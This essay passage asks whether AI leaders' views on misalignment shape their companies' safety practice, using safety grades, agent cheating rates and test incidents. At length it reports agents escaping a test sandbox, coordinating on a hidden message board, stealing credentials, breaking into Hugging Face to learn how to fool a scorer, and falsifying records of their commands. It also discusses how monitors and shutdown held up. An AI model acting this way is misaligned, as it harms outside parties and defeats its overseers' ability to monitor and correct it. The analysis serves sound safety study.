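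Concordia AI's monitoring gives further reason for concern. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. But the monitoring covers leading models from several countries, so the trend does not reflect Chinese developers alone.

Almost all the evidence of change points to growing concern. According to a separate Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025), China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, which it describes as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and Chinese institutions had by then begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. That summer the association hosted the first plenary on AI safety at China's main AI conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special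 Edition*. The rise in research papers, the 2026 framework and the *Qiushi* article came later.

Chinese officials and senior scientists therefore do not dismiss misalignment risk, although many of them may underestimate it. It is less clear whether the leaders of Chinese companies dismiss it. They probably give loss of control less attention than Anthropic or OpenAI does. But American companies also differ widely, and Huang's dismissal of extinction is blunter than anything in these Chinese sources.

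If a Chinese company held back a profitable model because the model had deceived its testers, that would be strong evidence that the company takes misalignment seriously. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence, because a company worried only about hackers might have released the model in the same way.

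## Comparing safety practice at companies with worried and unworried leaders

If dismissing misalignment risk makes developers less careful, companies with dismissive leaders should test their models less and publish less about the results than companies with worried leaders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, allows a rough check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the best grades, and the heads of all three have warned of catastrophe. But Elon Musk has warned of it too, and his company, xAI, got a failing grade. Meta scored higher than xAI even though Mark Zuckerberg downplays the danger.

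### How the index works

The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It published the fourth edition of the index in July 2026, with evidence up to June 3. Its staff gathered public documents, news reports and benchmark results on 37 indicators in six domains, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (the Chinese company Zhipu) answered the survey.

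Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they know best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domains. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero. OpenAI scored 2.28 and got a C, although a C+ is worth 2.3, so the institute seems to round down. This makes the scores more informative than the letters.

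The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral observer, since it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies to offset the competitive pressure to put profits before safety. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The reviewers include Stuart Russell, who argued with LeCun about the coffee robot, and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk. A panel of skeptics would probably have chosen different indicators.

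The index is also partly circular as a test of whether belief affects practice. One indicator is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so a worried leader can raise the company's grade just by talking. If all indicators in a domain counted equally, this one would determine a sixtieth of the overall score, or about 0.07 points at most. Reviewers may also be more generous to leaders who share their fears. However, the seven companies compared below stay in the same order when their letter grades are averaged without information sharing and existential safety, the domains where talk matters most.

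Missing evidence is a bigger weakness. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek, which reportedly does not share its test results, got an F for risk assessment.

### Seven companies compared

The table draws on the index and the companies' survey answers. The answers about outside testing cover models from the first half of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so practice may have changed since.

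| Company | Leader's stated view | Safety framework | Published report on testing | Outside testing before release | Safety staff | Grade (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei: about a 25% chance of catastrophe | Yes | System card | UK AI Security Institute | Several teams, no numbers | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman: has warned of extinction, more optimistic in recent years | Yes | System card | US and UK government institutes, five other groups | Several teams, no numbers | C (2.28) |
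| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis: AI risk is as serious as climate change | Yes | Model card, with a fuller report for major releases | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | No numbers | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg: finds the talk of doom surprising | Yes | Safety and preparedness report | Eight organizations | Two named teams, no numbers | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Elon Musk: has warned of AI risk for over a decade | Yes | Some results, with large gaps | No survey answer | No evidence of a meaningful team | F (0.65) |
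| DeepSeek | Little evidence of engagement with existential risk | No | Little or nothing on dangerous abilities | No survey answer | Unknown | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Plays down the risk and at times dismisses it | No | Little or nothing on dangerous abilities | No survey answer | Unknown | F (0.33) |

Mistral, a French company, best fits the claim that dismissing misalignment risk reduces safety effort. Reviewers found its leaders the most dismissive among the nine companies, and it came last on safety.

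Meta fits this pattern less well. It reported that Apollo Research had tested its Muse Spark model for loss of control and for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to get through training or tests. A company whose leader finds talk of doom surprising can evidently still check for the failures that such talk warns about. By contrast, Anthropic named only one outside tester, although it referred the institute to its system cards for more information. One reviewer described Anthropic's external footprint as minimal.

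The number of testers is a crude measure. Meta owns about half of Scale AI, one of its eight testers, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, used to run Scale. Meta also left out tests for manipulation. Reviewers gave Meta a D+ for risk assessment and each of the top three companies a C+.

Testing is not thorough even at companies whose leaders worry about misalignment. None of the nine companies ran trials on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people cause harm, and almost none had independent experts review its safety evaluations. OpenAI finished its outside tests only after employees had begun using the model widely, so a misaligned model could have damaged the company's own systems before the tests were done. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very powerful AI, was a D+.

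### Staff, money and computing power

The most direct test would compare how much each company spends on preventing misalignment, but companies publish almost nothing about this. The institute asked them how many technical employees work mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and those employees work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but didn't give their sizes. None of them said what share of computing power goes to safety work.

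OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to curing disease and making society resilient to AI. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of that within a year. But resilience includes much more than misalignment, and the foundation did not say how it would divide the money.

Without knowing companies' safety budgets, nobody can check the prediction in the first section that builders who see less danger spend less on safety. The index measures what companies document, and a company could write an excellent framework on a small budget or run expensive tests in secret.

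### xAI, a worried leader and a failing grade

Musk was worried about AI long before he had an AI company. By 2014 his warnings were prominent enough that Zuckerberg wanted him to tone them down. In March 2023 he signed a Future of Life Institute open letter that asked labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He announced xAI that July. He has since supported SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, and Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026.

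xAI's grade fell from a D in the winter 2025 index to an F in summer 2026, and its rank fell from fourth to seventh. The company also failed to answer the survey for the first time. This probably hurt its grade, since reviewers had less to go on, but Alibaba Cloud did not answer either and scored higher.

xAI does have a safety framework, and reviewers found some of its analysis of threats useful. It sets limits on risk, but it does not explain how crossing one would affect a release. It also names nobody with the authority to decide. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in the company's evaluations, which included no data on whether its models can do AI research. Reviewers also criticized xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors. That is misuse rather than misalignment, but it suggests weak testing in general.

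Musk was giving his warnings when he had no AI product to promote and no AI competitor to slow down. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that he does not believe them.

Racing is a more plausible explanation. The 2023 letter asked every lab to stop, and when no leading lab did, Musk may have decided to build AI anyway and cut corners to catch up.

Musk may also fear other people's AI more than his own. When he launched xAI, he said the safest approach he could think of was to build a "maximally curious" AI, which would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. If he believes this, he expects misalignment to be easy to prevent in one particular design. By the definition used here, he would then be a skeptic about his own models while sincerely fearing everyone else's. The index records leaders' public warnings but not how safe they think their own systems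 are, which may have more effect on what they spend on safety.

These explanations could all be true, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell the last two apart. Either way, xAI shows that having a worried leader is not enough to make a company's practices safe. Reviewers noted a gap between what Musk says and what his company does, and described xAI as largely silent on policy apart from his personal support for SB 1047.

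### How often agents cheat

The behavior of a company's models is a different kind of evidence from its documents. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

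| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven of 20 places in a ranking of how rarely AI agents engage in fraud, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Nvidia's result fits the claim that dismissing misalignment risk leads to carelessness, since its co-founder, Jensen Huang, calls the idea that AI will end humanity nonsense. But Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did even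 worse, and both come from companies with worried leaders.

Google's results are the clearest sign that leaders' beliefs cannot explain everything. Hassabis was in charge of both Google's best and worst models in the table, yet they are 54.8 percentage points apart, a wider gap than the 50.1 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Gemini 3.8 Flash is from Google's line of smaller, faster models and an older generation than Neon, so size and training methods may account for much of the difference. Google may also put more safety work into its flagship. But an earlier flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did badly in a July 2026 test of safeguards against misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the research organization FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

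The small differences at the top of the cheating table mean little. Each of the 25 scenarios accounts for 4% of a model's result, so Fable 5.2's entire rate could come from always cheating in little more than one scenario. Gray Swan is also not a complete outsider, since it tested GPT-5.5's safeguards before release. When OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute a list of evaluators with no financial ties, Gray Swan was not on it. This does not show bias, but it is a reason to want a second measurement.

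Other tests make the leaders look worse. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises with clear rules, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%.

A model may also cheat less because it recognizes a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to take a forbidden shortcut, which it did in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

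The result is tentative, and peralice spent only a couple of days on it. If it holds up, Gray Swan's figures could understate how often Fable 5.2 cheats in real work. In a broader benchmark that peralice helped develop, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, but the two tied in Gray Swan's test. Cheating rates from a single benchmark are evidently a poor guide to a company's safety effort.

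A low rate of cheating would not reveal a leader's beliefs, because every developer has a commercial reason to reduce it. A worried developer has an additional reason, which is that cheating may lead to worse behavior. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment.

### Break-ins during tests

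Concern about AI risk did not prevent serious incidents in 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that agents from Anthropic had also gone online from supposedly secure test environments and hacked into companies.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9. According to its September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

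*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a separate incident in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted against "real people and organizations" during tests run by the AISI. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that the models also showed signs of deception. The AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet. It was unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute exists to study dangerous AI, so its staff are very unlikely to have overlooked the risk because they dismissed it.

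Meta and Google had incidents too, and both companies confirmed them. CNN's August 2026 article *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* describes Meta's incident. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI leaders are worried, did much the same thing as a model from Meta, whose leader is not. The Anthropic incidents began with an ordinary engineering mistake, which a worried person can make as easily as anyone else. Concern might change how often a company looks for such events and whether it publishes them. A company that never tests its models' hacking abilities would have no test incidents to disclose, so a clean record is not good evidence of safety.

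### What so few companies can show

Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk have all warned of catastrophe, while Zuckerberg and Mistral's leaders play down the risk. The four companies with worried leaders have an average index score of 1.9, and the other two average about 0.8. That is a large gap, but it comes from only six companies. If belief made no difference and the same six scores were assigned at random, the two companies with unworried leaders would do at least this badly in 2 of the 15 possible pairings, or 13% of the time. Even if they had the two lowest scores, the probability would be 1 in 15, or about 7%. Researchers usually require less than 5% to rule out chance, so six companies split this way could not have met that standard whatever their scores.

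The result also depends on who counts as the leader. Hassabis answers to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said at a 2025 AI summit, "The biggest risk could be missing out." Counting Google DeepMind as unworried raises the 13% to 25%. Counting DeepSeek as unworried instead lowers it to about 6%, but little is known about what its leaders believe.

Even with more companies to compare, it would be hard to separate the effect of belief from the effects of money and size. In the first section's illustrative model, safety effort depends on the believed chance of disaster multiplied by what the builder would lose. A company with a tenth as much to lose therefore spends as little as one that thinks disaster is a tenth as likely. Mistral is much smaller than OpenAI or Google, so in this model it would spend less on safety even if its leaders were equally worried. A company with less capable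 models also has fewer dangerous abilities to test for. But money cannot be the whole explanation, since Meta scored lower than Anthropic and xAI scored lower than Z.ai, despite being far richer.

A company's founding purpose could also explain its safety practice. Anthropic says it started as a safety research lab, so it attracted employees who wanted to do that work, and they might keep doing it under a less worried chief executive. But Amodei and his co-founders chose that purpose because they were worried, so the effect of purpose is partly an effect of their belief.

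Competition seems to push companies to weaken their safety commitments whether or not their leaders are worried. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). In February 2026, around the time Amodei was giving some of his sharpest warnings, Anthropic replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, and Hassabis has said he would support one, but only if competitors in several countries stop too. Three of the four companies have worried leaders, so fear of falling behind explains this retreat better than dismissal of the risk does.

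Regulation also affects the grades. Companies updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so a longer framework may reflect legal advice more than a leader's concern. Reviewers attributed much of Z.ai's grade to Chinese rules. But Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which leads in AI safety regulation.

Following the same company over time avoids some of these problems, because its founding purpose stays the same and its size changes slowly. Between the last two editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Musk was still warning of catastrophe and Zuckerberg was still playing it down, so neither change fits a simple link between a leader's belief and the company's practice. But Meta had put Wang in charge of its AI work in 2025, and before joining he had co-written a paper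 warning that superintelligence could help rogue actors build biological weapons and attack critical infrastructure. His views may have affected Meta's testing more than Zuckerberg's did.

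## OpenAI and the belief that problems can be fixed after they appear

OpenAI relies on the belief that developers can discover most problems by deploying models and can correct them before they do lasting harm. Its leaders have never claimed that misalignment is impossible. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that some people in the field consider the risks of very advanced AI fictitious, but that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential".

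Two incidents tested that belief. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and began to withdraw it three days later. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the company took more than a week to find out.

### The case for releasing models in steps

OpenAI was once more cautious about releases. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that is very weak by today's standards. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains why the company changed its approach. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which a developer could only practice for by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of gradually improving systems, so it thinks the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

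Altman adds in his 2023 essay that a gradual transition gives the public and governments time to adapt. A practical argument for releasing in steps is that hundreds of millions of users will try things that no team of testers would think of.

Like LeCun's argument from gradual progress, this works only if the lessons of one system carry over to the next. It also leaves a gap even when models are not superintelligent, because releasing a model in steps controls only how quickly it reaches the public, and a model can already act while its developer is training and testing it.

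Developers who believe they can fix problems later are dismissing misalignment risk only if they expect the fixes to be easy. Altman's view on this is unclear. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him telling the New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety. His view therefore differs somewhat from that of the researchers who left OpenAI over safety, but he could disagree with them about methods and still expect the problem to be hard.

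### The withdrawal of a flattering model

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Users posted examples online. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI described the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had warned that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and early users seemed to like the new version, so the company released it.

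This is close to an ideal case for fixing a problem after it appears, because ordinary use exposed a fault that testing had missed and OpenAI could still go back to the old model.

Restoring the old model did not remove the underlying tendency. The research group Transluce later simulated 690,853 conversations with users in distress. GPT-4o encouraged users' delusions in 82% of chats, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, did so in about 6%, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. GPT-4o went through many versions, so the 82% does not describe the withdrawn update specifically. But the results suggest that OpenAI removed the most obvious symptom within days and took about a year to deal with most of the cause. Platformer thinks lawsuits over users' suicides contributed to the improvement, which supports Mark Zuckerberg's point about liability.

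### Shorter tests before release

A company that expects to fix problems after release has less reason to spend months looking for them beforehand. OpenAI's testing periods seem to have become shorter. The Verge reported in 2024 that the company had compressed the safety review of the original GPT-4o into one week. An unnamed OpenAI representative admitted that this was "not the best way to do it", though a spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners.

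In April 2025 the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that staff and outside groups now had days to test new models, where they had once had months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said they discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. A one-week test would probably have missed those. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can speed up tests for abilities that testers already know how to measure, but it helps less with a fault nobody has thought of, as the flattering update showed two weeks later.

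More time would not necessarily have stopped that update. Some testers had already noticed the problem, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than its measurements.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires a model to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally keep its models from hacking, to see their full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without open access to the internet.

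Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was the main victim. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–26 | During training, agents start leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service. Some reach the internet, and an OpenAI team sees signs of both |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity. The on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
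| July 4–7 | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service. OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 9 | Agents break out of the isolated computers used for the test |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's own systems |
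| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly confirms its role |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part.

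Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

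The investigation had limits. OpenAI gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free computing but no payment, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators write that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also had to rely on AI to read very long transcripts. One of the models they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was itself under investigation, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

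Wijk and colleagues' main correction is to OpenAI's account of the motive. In its statement of July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models had gone to Hugging Face to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. But the agents expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they wanted to learn how it worked and how to fool it. The scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

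### Why the agents kept going

Some of the ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI reports that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one the models had solved. The agents rarely gave up, and their methods became more extreme the longer they worked.

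Training had encouraged this. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that unauthorized messages between agents and attempts to cheat by probing the computer systems had both become more common as the run went on. Training rewards whatever produces a good score, so each successful cheat made similar cheating more likely.

OpenAI's slow response in May and June therefore allowed the fault to grow worse, because training continued while nobody dealt with it. An ordinary software bug would have stayed the same until someone fixed it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained during the weeks when the earlier board and the internet access were available.

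Some agents refused to take part. One called the activity "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning and left, and others argued against particular tactics. But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one, according to Platformer.

### The warnings from two employees

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the messages and reported on them on September 29, 2026, in an article Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

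Outside researchers described a similar attitude toward ordinary security. They said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of flaws that exposed employees' internal messages and ChatGPT users' conversations.

According to Yang's (2026) Chinese summary, *OpenAI Was Warned by Employees Before Its AI Went Out of Control*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly when outside researchers report flaws. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster.

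Yang adds that, according to employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, while Altman was not deeply involved. If that is right, Altman's public warnings about AI were a poor guide to how OpenAI ran its tests. Brockman's and Stuckey's beliefs may have mattered more, but both have said much less in public about what they believe.

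### Belief and deadline pressure

According to the employees, the executives responded by talking about the schedule and did not say that the models were harmless or that monitoring was useless. This suggests deadline pressure.

But executives will put a deadline ahead of safety only if the danger seems smaller than the cost of delay, and believing that problems can be fixed later makes the danger seem smaller. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better monitoring would delay a release by a week at a cost of $100 million, and would prevent an incident that costs $2 billion. The delay is worth it if the chance of an incident is above 5%. Executives who put the chance at 2% will skip the monitoring, and those who put it at 10% will pay for it.

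Suppose that executives accept the 10% chance but trust their staff to stop any incident after a tenth of the damage is done. They expect to lose only $20 million, so they skip the monitoring too. They underestimate only how much of the harm will happen before somebody steps in. With a looser deadline, the week's delay might cost only $10 million, and then even these executives would pay for the monitoring.

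A change in either the belief or the deadline would have changed the outcome, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. OpenAI's conduct after the breach suggests that belief did play a part, because the company accepted long delays while its competitors were still releasing models. Altman said that the attack had forced a pause in training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company also decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Phoenix's Chinese report, *OpenAI Executives Ignored Employees' Warnings* (2026).

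However, the breach also brought public anger and political attention, which would have made a company slow down whatever it believed. The pressure to release evidently remained, since Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Altman was still in Washington in late July pressing for a quick rollout of OpenAI's latest model.

OpenAI seems to have thought of a test as the place where staff discover danger, and to have paid too little attention to the harm a test could do. This narrower assumption probably mattered as well. The company knew how to reduce the danger and had put its strongest protections on the products it sells. It already monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the breach. After the incident, it found that the instructions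 and software around ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym.

Neither haste nor a general belief that problems can be fixed later fully explains the decision of June 27. The on-call staff had traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board, but still advised that the test could continue. They may have seen this as an odd case of cheating. Leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not understand the message board's significance either, although another team had seen signs of it in May.

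### Conditions for fixing after the fact

A developer who relies on fixing faults later needs three things to go right. Someone has to see the fault before it does more damage than the developer can undo. The fix has to remove whatever caused the fault, or it will return in another form. The system also must not hide the fault or resist the fix.

These conditions depend on one another. If a system hides what it does, the fault is harder to notice in time and the damage has longer to build up. The system can also make a failed repair look successful. A developer who is fairly confident of each condition separately should therefore be less confident of all of them if the system is deceptive.

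| Condition | Flattering GPT-4o update | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the fault in time | Yes, within three days | No, despite alerts in June and early July |
| The developer can undo the damage | Mostly, though not for any user it seriously harmed | Mostly, though nobody can take back copied data |
| The repair removes the cause | Only partly at first | Not in early July, and unproven since |
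| The system does not hide or resist | Yes | No, it falsified records, but it did not prevent a shutdown |

#### Seeing the fault in time

OpenAI argues that it can now meet this condition. It says its current monitoring system, in which one AI reads another's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for all tests in which a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

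The rule about pausing may be the more important change, because in June the alert worked but people decided not to act on it. Half an hour is still a long time for software. The agents averaged more than 500 messages an hour over the five days that Wijk and colleagues studied, and at that rate they could have exchanged over 250 before anyone had to stop them.

The claim about monitoring deserves some caution because OpenAI had improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight, and a monitor adjusted after an incident should be good at recognizing that incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Greenblatt, one of the investigators, also noted that the agents reasoned and wrote to one another in ordinary language, which future models might not do. Monitors that rely on reading a model's reasoning would then be much less useful.

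Still, preventing the July failure would not have required new science. In Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called reading agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" and said he didn't know why leading labs weren't doing it.

#### Undoing the damage

Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself, and replaced at least some of the stolen credentials before it knew where the attack had come from. Its first attempt to analyze the attack failed because commercial AI models refused to process the hostile code. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes how Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, which it ran on its own computers. OpenAI rebuilt the systems the agents had taken over and locked away the model responsible.

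The damage was largely reversible, but that was partly luck. The agents were looking for information about a scorer. With the same access, agents trying to destroy data or disrupt a service could have done far more harm in the eight days between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the alert at OpenAI.

The flattering model did nothing so dramatic, but a chatbot that encourages a person's delusions can cause permanent harm, even if the fault is easy to remove from the software.

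#### Removing the cause

OpenAI's first repair is the clearest evidence on this condition. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI blocked the routes the agents had used and took away their credentials. It resumed testing on July 7, and by July 8 the agents had found new routes to the internet and built a new message board. The repair blocked specific routes but didn't change the agents' tendency to look for new ones.

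OpenAI's later repairs address the causes that the investigations found. The company is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, to distrust instructions from unknown agents and to stay within their permissions. Careful diagnosis mattered, because if OpenAI had still believed its account of July 21, it might have concentrated on hiding the answers. METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents and look for the motives behind the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

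It is too early to tell whether the new training works. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents under it. More disclosures could mean more misbehavior or just better reporting. GPT-6.2 Astra's very low rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests is encouraging, though a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

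OpenAI also moved the assessment of biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Assessors who work beside the engineers may find the causes of problems sooner. But they may also find it harder to stop a release, and the two employees' emails had already failed to slow one.

#### Hiding and resistance

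The agents did try to hide what they were doing. They researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and sometimes made it look as if they had run a different command. Wijk and colleagues found this kind of falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents were targeting the scorer and may not have been trying to deceive the security staff, but a false record misleads anyone who reads it.

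In other ways the agents were easy to investigate, because they left tens of thousands of readable messages and wrote down their plans as they went. When OpenAI finally acted, it shut down every known copy of the internal model by the end of July, and it has reported no attempt by the agents to prevent this. People who trust shutdown as a safeguard can fairly cite this, although it was of no use until someone knew there was a reason to shut the model down.

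The blogger Scott Alexander asked how far a smarter model would have gone to cover its tracks, and whether it would have resisted shutdown to protect its score (Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*). Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a more alarming personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. She thinks another jump of the same size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that they will probably be capable of this within about six months.

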